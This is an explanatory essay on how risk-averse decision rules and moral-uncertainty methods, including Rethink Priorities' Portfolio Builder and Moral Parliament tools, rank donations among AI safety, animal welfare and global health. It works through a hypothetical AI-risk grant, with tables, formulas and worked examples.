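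Intuition is a poor guide to setting the threshold below which probabilities are ignored. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, but a threshold of 1% would rule out most public safety measures.

With a threshold, whether a grant counts at all also depends on its size. In the invented example at the start, $10 million removes one hundred-thousandth of a 5% risk, which gives it a one in two million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million would value this grant at nothing. If $30 million does three times as much, the same donor would count the larger grant in full, but three such donors giving $10 million each would value their own grants at nothing.

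### Two formulas for risk aversion

Other rules give less weight to unlikely benefits without a sharp cut-off. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by an adjusted probability of getting at least that much:

REU = x₁ + r(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃)(x₃ − x₂) + …

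Here x₁ is the worst outcome, P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, and r is a function that shrinks probabilities. Buchak's usual example is r(P) = P².

Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023) applies risk-weighted expected utility (REU) to a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. The expected value is $50. Under REU, the gambler is certain of at least −$100 and has a 0.5 chance of getting $300 more. The risk weighting squares that 0.5 to 0.25, so the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, and the gambler should refuse it.

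Weighted linear utility (WLU), which Bottomley and Williamson set out in 2023, bases the adjustment on how good each outcome is, not on its rank. Worse outcomes get a larger weight, w:

WLU = Σ p·w(x)·x / Σ p·w(x)

If losing $100 gets three times the weight of winning $200, the coin toss is again worth −$25. But multiplying every payoff by a thousand can make an acceptable bet unacceptable under WLU, whereas it never changes whether a bet is acceptable under REU.

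In a hypothetical choice between saving 100 people for certain and a one in a million chance of saving a billion people, the gamble has the higher expected value, at 1,000 lives compared with 100. If REU squares the probability, the chance is weighted at one in a trillion. The gamble then counts as 0.001 lives, and the certain option counts for 100,000 times as much.

A much milder adjustment than squaring would also reverse the choice. Raising the probability to the power of 1.17 makes the two options about equal, and any higher power favours saving the 100. But squaring does not rule out fanaticism, because it would still favour the gamble if more than 100 trillion lives could be saved.

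### Bad outcomes and wasted donations

A risk-averse donor may worry about how badly things could go for the world or about whether their own donation achieves anything. Applying the same formula to these two worries leads to very different recommendations.

For a donor who is risk-averse about how the world turns out, the outcomes in the formula are states of the world, and extinction is among the worst. Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction from 5% by one in a million, so the chance of survival rises from 95% to 95.0001%. Squaring both figures gives a gain of about 1.9 in a million, nearly twice the gain under expected value. A benefit that is the same whether or not humanity survives keeps its ordinary value, so this kind of risk aversion makes preventing extinction look better by comparison.

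That holds only when the risk is below 50%. At an 80% risk, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.4 in a million, less than half the gain under expected value, because survival is then an unlikely good outcome, which the rule discounts. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *On the desire to make a difference* that aversion to bad worlds can strengthen or weaken the case for reducing catastrophic risk.

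Difference-making risk aversion means giving extra weight to the chance that one's own money achieves nothing or does harm. The outcomes in the formula are now the changes the grant causes. In the same example, the grant has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction. Squaring reduces that to one in a trillion, so the rule that nearly doubled the grant's value before now divides it by a million. A large enough grant for malaria nets loses little value, because it is almost certain to save somebody.

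Donors may also dislike acting on probabilities they don't trust, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A person who has seen a coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and a person who knows nothing about the coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the second may refuse a bet that the first accepts. An estimate of the probability that an AI safety grant will work is much more like the second person's 50%. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak argues that both risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can give a donor good reason to divide money among several charities.

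### Is difference-making risk aversion selfish?

Greaves and colleagues argue that someone who only wants the world to be better can't have this kind of risk aversion. In one of their examples, if the donor does nothing, the world will have 10 units of value if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails.

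| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World under option A | 20 | 10 |
| World under option B | 10 | Slightly more than 20 |

Under A, the world is equally likely to end up at 10 or 20. Under B, it is equally likely to end up at 10 or slightly more than 20, so B is better for the world. But a donor who is risk-averse about the difference they make chooses A, because it is certain to achieve something. Under the squaring rule, the donor chooses A as long as B's payoff on tails is below 40.

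In the second example, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but also does slight harm. Exactly one of the two risky projects will save four lives, and the other will save none. If both donors choose the risky projects, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. Two difference-making risk-averse donors would both choose the safe projects, which save the same four lives but also do harm.

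Greaves and colleagues suggest that such donors may really want their own lives to have meaning, and call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". They don't say that acting on this desire is always wrong, only that it isn't benevolence. Their criticism is most damaging to donors who say they only want to do the most good.

Clatterbuck offers a less self-centred defence. One action might make one of 1,000 possible futures far better and leave the rest unchanged, while another might make most of them a little better. Someone could think it matters how many futures improve, regardless of who improves them. This defence answers the charge of selfishness, but the donor would still choose A in the coin example, even though B is better for the world.

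Bed nets leave the world slightly better in nearly every future, so choosing them over AI safety isn't the same mistake. But like option B, AI safety work helps in just those futures that would otherwise go worst. A donor who considers only the difference the grant makes overlooks this.

### What the CURVE papers found

Clatterbuck's paper uses stylised numbers to compare two projects of similar cost. One raises the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 to 0 each, and the other raises the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 to 50 each. The paper assumes a 10% chance that shrimp are sentient.

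Helping the shrimp is worth 100,000 units in expectation, 190,000 to a donor averse to bad worlds, and 10,000 to a donor averse to making no difference. Helping the people is worth 40,000 in all three cases. Aversion to bad worlds therefore widens the shrimp project's lead, while aversion to making no difference puts the people ahead of the shrimp. A third project, which helps a million chickens with a 90% chance of being sentient, ranks first in all three cases.

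Duffy added projects to reduce existential risk and used more realistic inputs. The "risky" projects have larger expected effects but are less likely to work and more likely to backfire than the "conservative" ones. Duffy modelled both kinds with "near-term" benefits, which last 100 to 1,000 years, and "long-term" benefits, which last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The paper applies REU to the state of the world. It applies WLU and a version of REU called DMREU to the difference a donation makes. Under DMREU and WLU, an existential risk project counts as making a difference only if it changes whether a catastrophe happens. Another rule, "expected difference made" (EDM), gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe but penalises uncertainty about the size and direction of the change.

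The table gives Duffy's scores in orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units, 0 means between −10 and 10, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | DMREU, moderate | WLU, moderate | EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | REU, moderate | REU, higher ambiguity aversion |
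|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky | 5 | −5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Long-term conservative | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Near-term risky | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Near-term conservative | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hen campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shrimp ammonia | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shrimp stunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

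Long-term existential risk projects rank first under expected value. Under DMREU and WLU, campaigns for hens tie for first with a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds, followed by bed nets. Under EDM, even with strong ambiguity aversion, conservative existential risk projects do well because they are likely to lower the risk at least a little. Risky existential risk projects score below zero under the same conditions, so the choice of project matters as much as the choice of cause.

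Aversion to bad worlds favored existential risk projects less than the simple example above suggests. Duffy's bad worlds also include worlds where billions of hens or shrimp suffer, and REU raised the value of hen campaigns relative to the other causes.

To set the level of risk aversion in DMREU, Duffy asks how likely a gamble to save 1,000 people must be to succeed before the donor prefers it to saving 10 people for certain. A donor who maximizes expected value would answer 1%. A donor who answers 3% should reject all of the existential risk projects. At 5%, the level used in the table, nets come within a factor of ten of the shrimp ammonia project. If r raises the probability to a power, an answer of 3% corresponds to an exponent of about 1.31, and 5% to about 1.54. Clatterbuck squared the probability, which corresponds to an answer of 10%.

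The negative scores arise because projects can backfire. Suppose a project has a two in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one in a million chance of causing one of the same size. With a power of 1.54, the chance of success counts as 1.7 in a billion, while the chance of harm counts as about 1.5 in a million. The harm therefore outweighs the benefit by about 900 to one.

The results for hens were the most stable. Hen campaigns averted over ten times as much suffering as nets at almost every level of risk aversion, and came out as harmful only at the highest level of WLU that Duffy tested. These results depend on Rethink Priorities' moral weights, however. If a sentient hen's welfare range is between 0.01 and 0.04 of a human's, hen campaigns probably still avert more suffering than nets, but less than ten times as much.

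Risk aversion can also change rankings within a cause. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success had roughly the same expected value as nets, but low to moderate difference-making risk aversion at least halved its value relative to nets.

Rethink Priorities has not adopted any one of these rules. It says it will keep calculating expected value, which it thinks usually gives the same answer as expected value with tiny probabilities rounded down to zero. It also plans to use REU and WLU to look for options that do well under several rules.

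### The Portfolio Builder Tool

Duffy's paper ranks projects for a small donation and ignores diminishing returns. The Portfolio Builder Tool accounts for them and divides a budget among global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It can also score a user's proposed split.

The user answers four questions or enters custom settings. For each cause, these cover how much good the first $1,000 does, how quickly returns diminish, and the chances that the spending succeeds, does nothing or backfires. The user then picks a decision rule: expected value, DMREU, WLU, or expected value with the most extreme results removed. A user who can't decide can split their confidence among the rules.

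The tool's standard curves are isoelastic, so the value of the next dollar falls by the same proportion each time total spending doubles. If S is the amount already spent, the next dollar has value proportional to S^(−η). With η at 0, returns don't diminish. With η at 0.5, a dollar does a tenth as much good once spending has grown a hundredfold. A negative η gives increasing returns. Users can choose a default, optimistic or pessimistic curve for each cause or set their own.

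Risk-averse donors have a reason to split a budget even without diminishing returns. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of achieving nothing, giving to both lowers the chance that the whole donation achieves nothing to 25%.

One example from Rethink Priorities uses optimistic assumptions about health and animal projects. It uses pessimistic assumptions about whether existential risk projects will work or backfire, but assumes a very large payoff if they succeed. Under expected value, the tool allocates the whole budget to existential risk. Under DMREU with a power of 1.54, the 5% setting in Duffy's test, it splits the budget between health and animals and allocates nothing to existential risk.

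If the value of existential risk work is multiplied by 10 or 100, the tool again allocates all the money to it under several rules, including expected value without the most extreme 0.2% of results. The recommendation therefore depends on the assumed value of the future as well as the donor's attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities presents the tool as a way to explore assumptions, not as a guide to the correct split.

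The tool's listed inputs do not include the probability of AI catastrophe, and the tool groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war in one existential risk category. A user who raises their estimate of AI risk has to work out how this affects the chance of success or the size of the payoff, then change those settings.

### Why a higher risk estimate may change little

A donor with difference-making risk aversion cares about the chance that a grant changes the outcome, which is p × f in the basic formula. That chance can be tiny even when p is high. Greaves and colleagues make a related point about rules that ignore small probabilities, which is that the small probability is the donor's chance of making a difference rather than the chance of extinction.

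The table uses the earlier hypothetical $10 million grant, which removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk, and counts only the 8 billion people alive now. Spending the same money on malaria nets would save about 1,800 people, at $5,500 per life.

| Probability of AI catastrophe | Chance that the grant prevents it | Expected lives saved | Lives saved after squaring the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
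| 5% | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.8 |

Under expected value, the grant scores higher than nets in every row, and a higher p widens the gap. Under the squaring rule, nets score more than 2,000 times higher than the grant, even if catastrophe is certain without the grant. Raising p from 5% to 50% multiplies the grant's score by 100, which is too little to change the ranking.

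The estimate of catastrophe risk can again change the ranking if far more lives are at stake. If preventing the catastrophe saves a million billion future lives, the squared score is 250 at a 5% risk and 25,000 at a 50% risk, which moves the grant from below bed nets to above them. Squaring the probability also favours larger grants to the same project. A thousand such grants would together have a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe at a 5% risk. Scored as one programme, they get 1,000 times the total they get when scored separately, although their effect on the world is the same.

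A higher p can lower the score of a project that might backfire. In the example with a two in a million chance of success and a one in a million chance of harm, suppose a tenfold rise in p multiplies both chances by ten. With a power of 1.54, the harm still outweighs the benefit by more than 250 to one, and the project's score becomes about ten times as negative. A donor who follows this rule and becomes more worried about AI would have to find safer projects before giving more to AI safety.

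## Moral uncertainty and the Moral Parliament Tool

Donors who use a cross-cause model have to decide how much hens matter, whether to count people who don't exist yet, and how to value small chances of large benefits. Many are unsure about all three, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. A donor who thinks there is a 40% chance that future people matter as much as present ones may not want to act only on the answer that seems most plausible, because that would mean giving as if the 40% chance were zero.

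### Three rules and a dinner

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the problem with Kira, who is ordering dinner. She divides her credence (her degree of belief) among four moral views. Under the first three, she must do whatever produces the most welfare, but they differ on whose welfare counts. Kira would enjoy the pork pie most and the lentil curry least.

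| Dish | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count too (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |

If Kira follows the view she finds most credible, she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that ordering it is wrong. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. A third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), scores each dish by how strongly each view supports it, multiplies each score by her credence in that view and adds up the results. Under MEC, she would probably order the curry, because it gives her only a little less pleasure on the first view, while each of the other dishes involves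 a serious wrong on at least one of the other views.

All three rules have problems. The first depends on how people divide up views. Somebody with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, and 10% in egoism would have to act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%. The second rule ignores how much is at stake. MEC takes the stakes into account, but a view with extreme stakes can determine the decision. If Kira gave a tiny credence to the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, that view could determine most of what she does. MEC also needs a common scale for comparing the views, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

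### Delegates who bargain

Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative in which each moral view has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to your credence in that view. The delegates negotiate and vote, and you do what they decide. Bostrom and Toby Ord regarded this as a metaphor more than a precise theory.

In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to offer small minorities a compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so a fringe option can't win by luck. Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it.

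A moral view's influence in this parliament depends only on its credence, so a view doesn't gain influence by treating the stakes as extremely high. Splitting utilitarianism into ten versions doesn't change the result either, because the same number of delegates still vote the same way.

A parliament's votes can be inconsistent. Suppose three views have equal credence, and the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Separate votes can also produce a series of choices that is worse according to every view than another available series, much as fixed yearly budgets for each cause can prevent trades that would suit everyone. Newberry and Ord accept that only a single negotiation over all of a person's future choices would remove this problem, and that nobody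 could work out its result. They think some problem of this kind is close to unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.

### How the tool scores a project

In 2024, Rethink Priorities turned the metaphor into software with the Moral Parliament Tool.

A worldview in the tool is a set of numbers, mostly from 0 (doesn't matter) to 1 (matters fully), in five categories:

- whose welfare counts, among humans and various kinds of animals
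- whether people count if they are alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the distant future
- how much creating good things matters compared with preventing bad ones
- what makes an outcome good, such as pleasure, flourishing or justice
- how much risk to accept.

For example, the tool's hedonistic consequentialist cares only about pleasure and pain, and weights animals by Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. The Kantian gives full weight to humans and none to animals, cares only about justice and equity, and is very averse to risk. The person-affecting consequentialist counts only people alive now. Users can change any of these settings or add their own worldview.

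The tool comes with 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a profile that shows how its benefits are divided within each of the same categories. Suppose a project gives 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals, and a worldview weights humans at 1 and birds and mammals at 0.2. In that category, the project keeps 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%, of its value.

Each project also has a scale, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully. The tool adjusts the scale for the chances that the project achieves nothing, backfires or succeeds spectacularly. It then combines all this into one score for each project under each worldview.

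Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly so that the worldviews would rank the projects in an intuitive order. That makes sense for a teaching tool, but it means the default rankings aren't independent evidence about which cause is best.

### Where AI risk enters

The tool has no input for the probability of AI catastrophe, so a user's estimate of that risk can affect the result only through a project's scale and its chances of success and failure.

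Three of the projects in Rethink Priorities' published comparison concern catastrophic risk. One works on AI, one on pandemics, and the third, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed.

For projects like these, success means averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, so the chance of success corresponds to p × f in the basic formula. A user who thinks the risk is ten times higher should make success ten times as likely and adjust the chance of backfiring as well. Multiplying the scale by ten instead has the same effect on expected value, but under a risk-averse worldview that squares probabilities, it makes the benefit count for only ten times as much, rather than 100 times.

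Rethink Priorities tested how scale affects the Cassandra Fund's results. The fund's default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of a shrimp project, yet it doesn't rank first under any worldview. In a parliament that represents all worldviews equally, it does poorly under MEC, bargaining and approval voting. If its scale is ten times larger, it does well under MEC and bargaining, but still not under approval voting. One reason is the person-affecting view, under which the fund's score is the same however valuable the future is.

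### The allocation rules

The tool offers several ways to get from scores to a budget.

- My Favorite Theory follows the worldview with the most delegates.
- MEC averages each project's scores, weighted by credence, and chooses the allocation with the highest average.
- Under approval voting, delegates approve every allocation that comes close enough to the best one by their own standards. The most widely approved allocation wins. The user can set how close is close enough.
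- Under ranked choice voting, delegates rank the projects themselves, and the winner gets all the money.
- The moral marketplace gives each worldview a share of the budget equal to its credence, to spend as it likes.
- Nash bargaining also starts from those shares but lets worldviews make deals.

Nash bargaining, named after a standard solution in game theory, chooses the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. When credences are unequal, it raises each gain to the power of that party's credence.

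A deal between worldviews can leave all of them better off. Suppose two worldviews each control half the budget. Each scores its own favourite project at 10, the other's favourite at 0, and a third project at 8. If each spends its half on its own favourite, each gets a score of 5. If they both fund the third project, each gets 8.

### When the rule matters more than the risk

A hypothetical donor has 60% credence in view A and 40% in view B. Under view A, AI safety scores 10 and malaria nets score 8. Under view B, AI safety scores 0 and malaria nets score 30, perhaps because only nearly certain benefits count.

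Following the most credible view means funding AI safety. Under MEC, AI safety averages 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) and nets average 16.8 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 30), so the money goes to nets. The table shows what happens if only view A's score for AI safety changes. It counts a project as approved under a view if the project gets at least 75% of that view's top score, and it ignores diminishing returns.

| Rule | A scores AI safety at 5 | At 10 | At 100 |
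|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible view | Nets | AI safety | AI safety |
| MEC | Nets | Nets | AI safety |
| Approval voting | Nets | Nets | AI safety |
| Moral marketplace | Nets | 60% AI safety, 40% nets | 60% AI safety, 40% nets |

When the score is halved, every rule favours nets, and when it is ten times higher, every rule gives AI safety most or all of the money. In between, the outcome depends on the rule. If view A's score is proportional to its estimate of AI risk, and a 5% risk gives a score of 10, the most credible view favours AI safety when the risk is above 4%, while MEC favours it only above 14%. A donor whose estimate rises from 5% to 10% would not change their allocation under either rule.

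The results also depend on small details of each rule. If approval requires a project to get at least 85% of a view's top score, nets lose view A's approval in the middle column, and AI safety wins the vote by 60% to 40%. The result of bargaining depends on what happens without a deal. If each view's share of the money is then spent as that view favors, A and B have nothing to trade, and the split stays at 60/40. If no money is spent without a deal, the Nash formula gives everything to nets in the middle column and 57% to AI safety in the last column.

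### Can the scores be compared?

The MEC result in this case depends on view B's 30 being in the same units as view A's 10. Dividing B's scores by ten does not change its preferences, but AI safety and nets then tie at 6. Dividing them by 15 puts AI safety ahead, and neither view provides a basis for choosing a scale.

One response is to normalise the views, for instance by giving each view's best option a score of 1 and its worst 0. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a version that gives every view's scores the same variance. In the invented case, both methods turn MEC into a simple vote, which AI safety wins by 60% to 40%.

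Normalising gives view A's preference for AI safety the same strength whether the original score was 10 or 100. In a choice between two projects, a higher risk estimate therefore matters only if it changes which one scores higher under a view. With more projects, a higher estimate also shrinks the differences between the other projects' scores, but it still can't give the view more influence overall. Donors who think a large risk should count for more than a small one have a reason to dislike this, while those who worry about fanaticism may see it as an advantage.

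Voting rules avoid the comparison because they use only what each view prefers or accepts. But they can let one view's mild preference outweigh a preference that another view considers a matter of life and death.

### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to resemble the effective altruism community. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other kinds of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Rethink Priorities gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds, a quarter of whom care only about reducing suffering. The remaining third included a large group of egalitarians, who represented people focused on the treatment of animals.

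These delegates divided money among nine projects, three for each cause. The health group included tuberculosis treatment, cash transfers and a project on the just treatment of humans. The animal group included legal work for chickens and a shrimp welfare project.

| Rule | Allocation |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Strongly favours catastrophic risk |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | All to shrimp welfare |
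| Approval voting | Some for every cause, but little for standard health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread across projects and causes |

The delegates and the scores are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the rule. Rethink Priorities also concluded that, for the kinds of views popular in this community, facts about the projects matter at least as much as moral uncertainty. If the Cassandra Fund had no downsides and a 10% chance of success, about half of the worldviews would rank it first even with a fairly modest scale. Almost every worldview would rank an arts charity first if its scale were set high enough. The team found it hard to agree on the settings and thought many worldviews and projects could plausibly have been given quite different numbers.

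Rethink Priorities' chief executive used the tool to argue for more humility in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025). Davis tried several sets of credences, including equal credence in all the tool's worldviews. With the same moral and factual assumptions, changing the rule for combining worldviews could send at least 75% of the money to any of the three causes.

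The list of projects also affected the results. Davis added a tenth project, on replacing the worst methods of pest control, to a parliament made up only of consequentialists. This changed the allocation substantially under the Borda rule, which gives projects points for their place in each delegate's ranking, but only slightly under the other rules. A new project can therefore affect how much money existing projects receive, even if nothing about them has changed.

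The list of worldviews can have a larger effect. Davis imagines a donor with 10% credence in an ordinary moral theory and 0.1% in a copy of it in which all the stakes are 100,000 times higher. Under MEC, the copy has 1,000 times the influence of the original. The copy is implausible, but it is hard to be certain enough that it is false to stop it from dominating. Rules that use only rankings don't have this problem.

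Davis thinks the philosophical case for any one rule is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial in social science, which most effective altruists would treat with suspicion. Davis argues that donors can still tell good charities from bad ones, because a charity that does the same thing as another but less efficiently ranks lower under every rule. The uncertainty is about comparisons between promising projects in different causes, which are the comparisons cross-cause models are built to make. Davis takes this uncertainty as a reason to diversify, but doesn't defend that step at length. A donor who is sure that MEC is the right rule has no reason to diversify except diminishing returns.

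### Contractualism and malaria nets

Every rule above starts with a score for how much good a project does overall. Some moral theories reject that starting point. One is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which says that an act is wrong if you can't justify it to each person it affects. People can object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints don't add up to one large one.

In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Rescuing Jones means cutting off the broadcast to millions of viewers for ten minutes. If there are enough viewers, their lost enjoyment might add up to more than Jones's pain. A contractualist would rescue Jones anyway, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

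Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply this to charity in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

1. A contractualist should prevent a grave harm to a few people before tiny harms to any number of others.
2. The same holds for risks of harm. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, 200 others each have a 1% chance, and you can protect either Amy or the 200. Protecting the 200 would save two lives on average and protecting Amy half a life, but Amy's claim is far stronger than anybody else's.
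3. Nets lower some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction risk lowers anyone's.

Future people add little to the case for preventing extinction. Even one couple could have an enormous number of different children, so any particular possible person is very unlikely ever to exist and therefore has almost no claim.

In GiveWell's Guinea example, discussed earlier, nets protected 1,431 people and prevented 1.3 deaths, so each person's risk of death fell by about one in 1,100. The hypothetical $10 million AI safety grant removes one hundred-thousandth of a 5% risk, which lowers each living person's risk by one in two million. A net recipient's claim is therefore about 1,800 times as strong. Even if catastrophe were certain without the grant, the net recipient's claim would still be about 90 times as strong.

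Fischer and the co-author concede that AI safety would be the better choice if the risk to people alive today were high enough and the donor could reduce it by enough, but they doubt that most people's estimates are that extreme. However, the comparison also depends on how much money a single decision allocates. Spending more on AI safety strengthens everyone's claim, whereas spending more on nets protects more people without strengthening any one person's claim. If returns didn't diminish, $10 billion would remove 1% of the AI risk. At a 5% risk, that lowers each person's chance of death by one in 2,000, which is more than half as much as a net does. Some contractualists let the number of people count when claims are nearly equal, in which case 8 billion people might well outweigh those who need nets. The argument for nets is therefore much stronger for an individual donor than for a government.

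Many people find the second step's treatment of risk hard to accept. A commenter on *If contractualism, then AMF* imagines two missiles, one that will certainly kill Bob and one that will kill 1,000 unidentified people in large cities. If the cities are big enough, each resident's risk is tiny, so this version of contractualism implies that we should save Bob, which the commenter finds absurd. A contractualist could avoid this result by judging claims by what actually happens to people instead of by their chances beforehand. But then mass vaccination becomes hard to justify, because a few people will suffer serious side effects and could object, even though the vaccine was a good bet for them when they took it.

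A donor with 10% credence in contractualism still needs a rule for combining it with other views, and the choice of rule isn't neutral between moral theories. The moral marketplace would put 10% of the budget into nets for contractualism, and My Favorite Theory would ignore contractualism if any other view had more credence. MEC requires turning contractualism into a score, though it was never meant to produce one. Davis suspects that Scanlon would reject MEC and perhaps every voting rule, since they all allow a strong individual claim to lose to many weaker ones.

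### From the tool to a fund

Rethink Priorities later let users load their own worldviews and projects into the tool. It also published several ready-made parliaments, including one for choosing among farmed animals and another for choosing among the health charities that GiveWell evaluates, with the option of counting effects on animals. *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, a Rethink Priorities funding proposal, acknowledged that the first version was too complicated for some donors and suggested a short quiz. Donor Compass, the Cross-Cause Fund's quiz, now serves much the same purpose.

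The fund relies on the parliamentary approach for real grants. According to Rethink Priorities, the current model uses six allocation rules. Each produces its own split of the budget, and the final split is a weighted average of the six, which in effect applies the moral marketplace to the rules themselves. This prevents any one rule from deciding everything, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the method tends to spread money rather than concentrate it. Rethink Priorities also says the model only approximates what non-consequentialist theories would recommend, because it has to add up benefits and give every option a single number.

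An example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the rules can disagree. A donor with $10 million cares only about humans and gives some weight to the distant future. They have 20% credence in taking expected value at face value and 80% in a sceptical view that discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes. The last column below is the weighted average that MEC uses.

| Fund | Expected value (20%) | Sceptical view (80%) | Average |
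|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^30 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^30 |
| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 | −2.1 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | 19,842 |

If the budget is divided in proportion to the donor's credence in each view, and each share goes to the charity that view favors, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under MEC, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, although the donor is 80% confident in a view on which Sentinel Bio's grants do harm on average. GiveWell would get the money instead only if the donor's credence in taking expected value at face value fell below about 4%.

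The AI fund gets nothing in either case. It scores about a tenth as much as the biosecurity fund under expected value, and it has the worst score in the table under the sceptical view, because discounting the best outcomes leaves the chance of doing harm. If a higher estimate of AI risk made both of the fund's scores ten times larger, it would score almost as much as the biosecurity fund under expected value, and discounting the other funds by just 2% for AI risk would put it ahead. The AI fund would then receive the $2 million if each view's share were spent according to that view. Under MEC it would still receive nothing, and its average score would be ten times as negative as before.

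## How far the rankings depend on the AI risk estimate

A higher estimate of AI risk changes only some of the allocations in the earlier sections. A modeller can find out which by changing one input at a time, calculating the break-even probability (the AI risk estimate at which AI safety work and another cause are equally cost-effective), or measuring how much each input contributes to the spread in a simulation's results.

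### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to vary one input across its plausible range, hold the others fixed, and see whether the order of the causes changes. Rethink Priorities has published a small test of this kind, using the two views in the Donor Compass example discussed earlier. Switching from expected value to the sceptical view, with everything else unchanged, moves the whole $10 million from the biosecurity fund to GiveWell.

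Rethink Priorities does not run the same test on AI risk, and these examples set the discount that AI catastrophe imposes on other funds to zero. However, the published scores suggest that, under the expected value worldview, the AI fund would stay ahead of GiveWell even if the risk were a trillion trillion times lower, while a tenfold higher risk would bring it roughly level with the biosecurity fund. In the full model, according to Rethink Priorities, small changes in how total extinction risk is divided among AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons can move a significant part of the allocation.

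The closest thing to a published test of the AI risk input is a Rethink Priorities trial that discounted funds outside AI by 90%, which gave AI safety only a little more money. A higher risk should also raise the value of the AI fund itself, but the trial left that value unchanged. Rethink Priorities says it is preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis. Its work so far suggests that beliefs about animals' moral weight, attitudes to risk and cluelessness matter at least as much as the cost-effectiveness estimates.

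Rethink Priorities found that the value of preventing extinction in the CCM depends above all on how long humanity lasts and how fast its population expands after the present danger. Other inputs, such as the value of an individual life, made little difference. Muñoz Morán varied the path of total extinction risk, without separating AI from other dangers. None of these tests isolates the probability of AI catastrophe, so users have to calculate its effect themselves.

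### The break-even probability

The hypothetical $10 million grant described earlier removes one part in 100,000 of the risk of AI catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone and only the 8.2 billion people now alive count. The alternative is a health charity that averts a death for $5,000.

| Probability of AI catastrophe | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
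| 5% | 4,100 | $2,400 |
| 1% | 820 | $12,200 |
| 0.38% | 312 | $32,100 |

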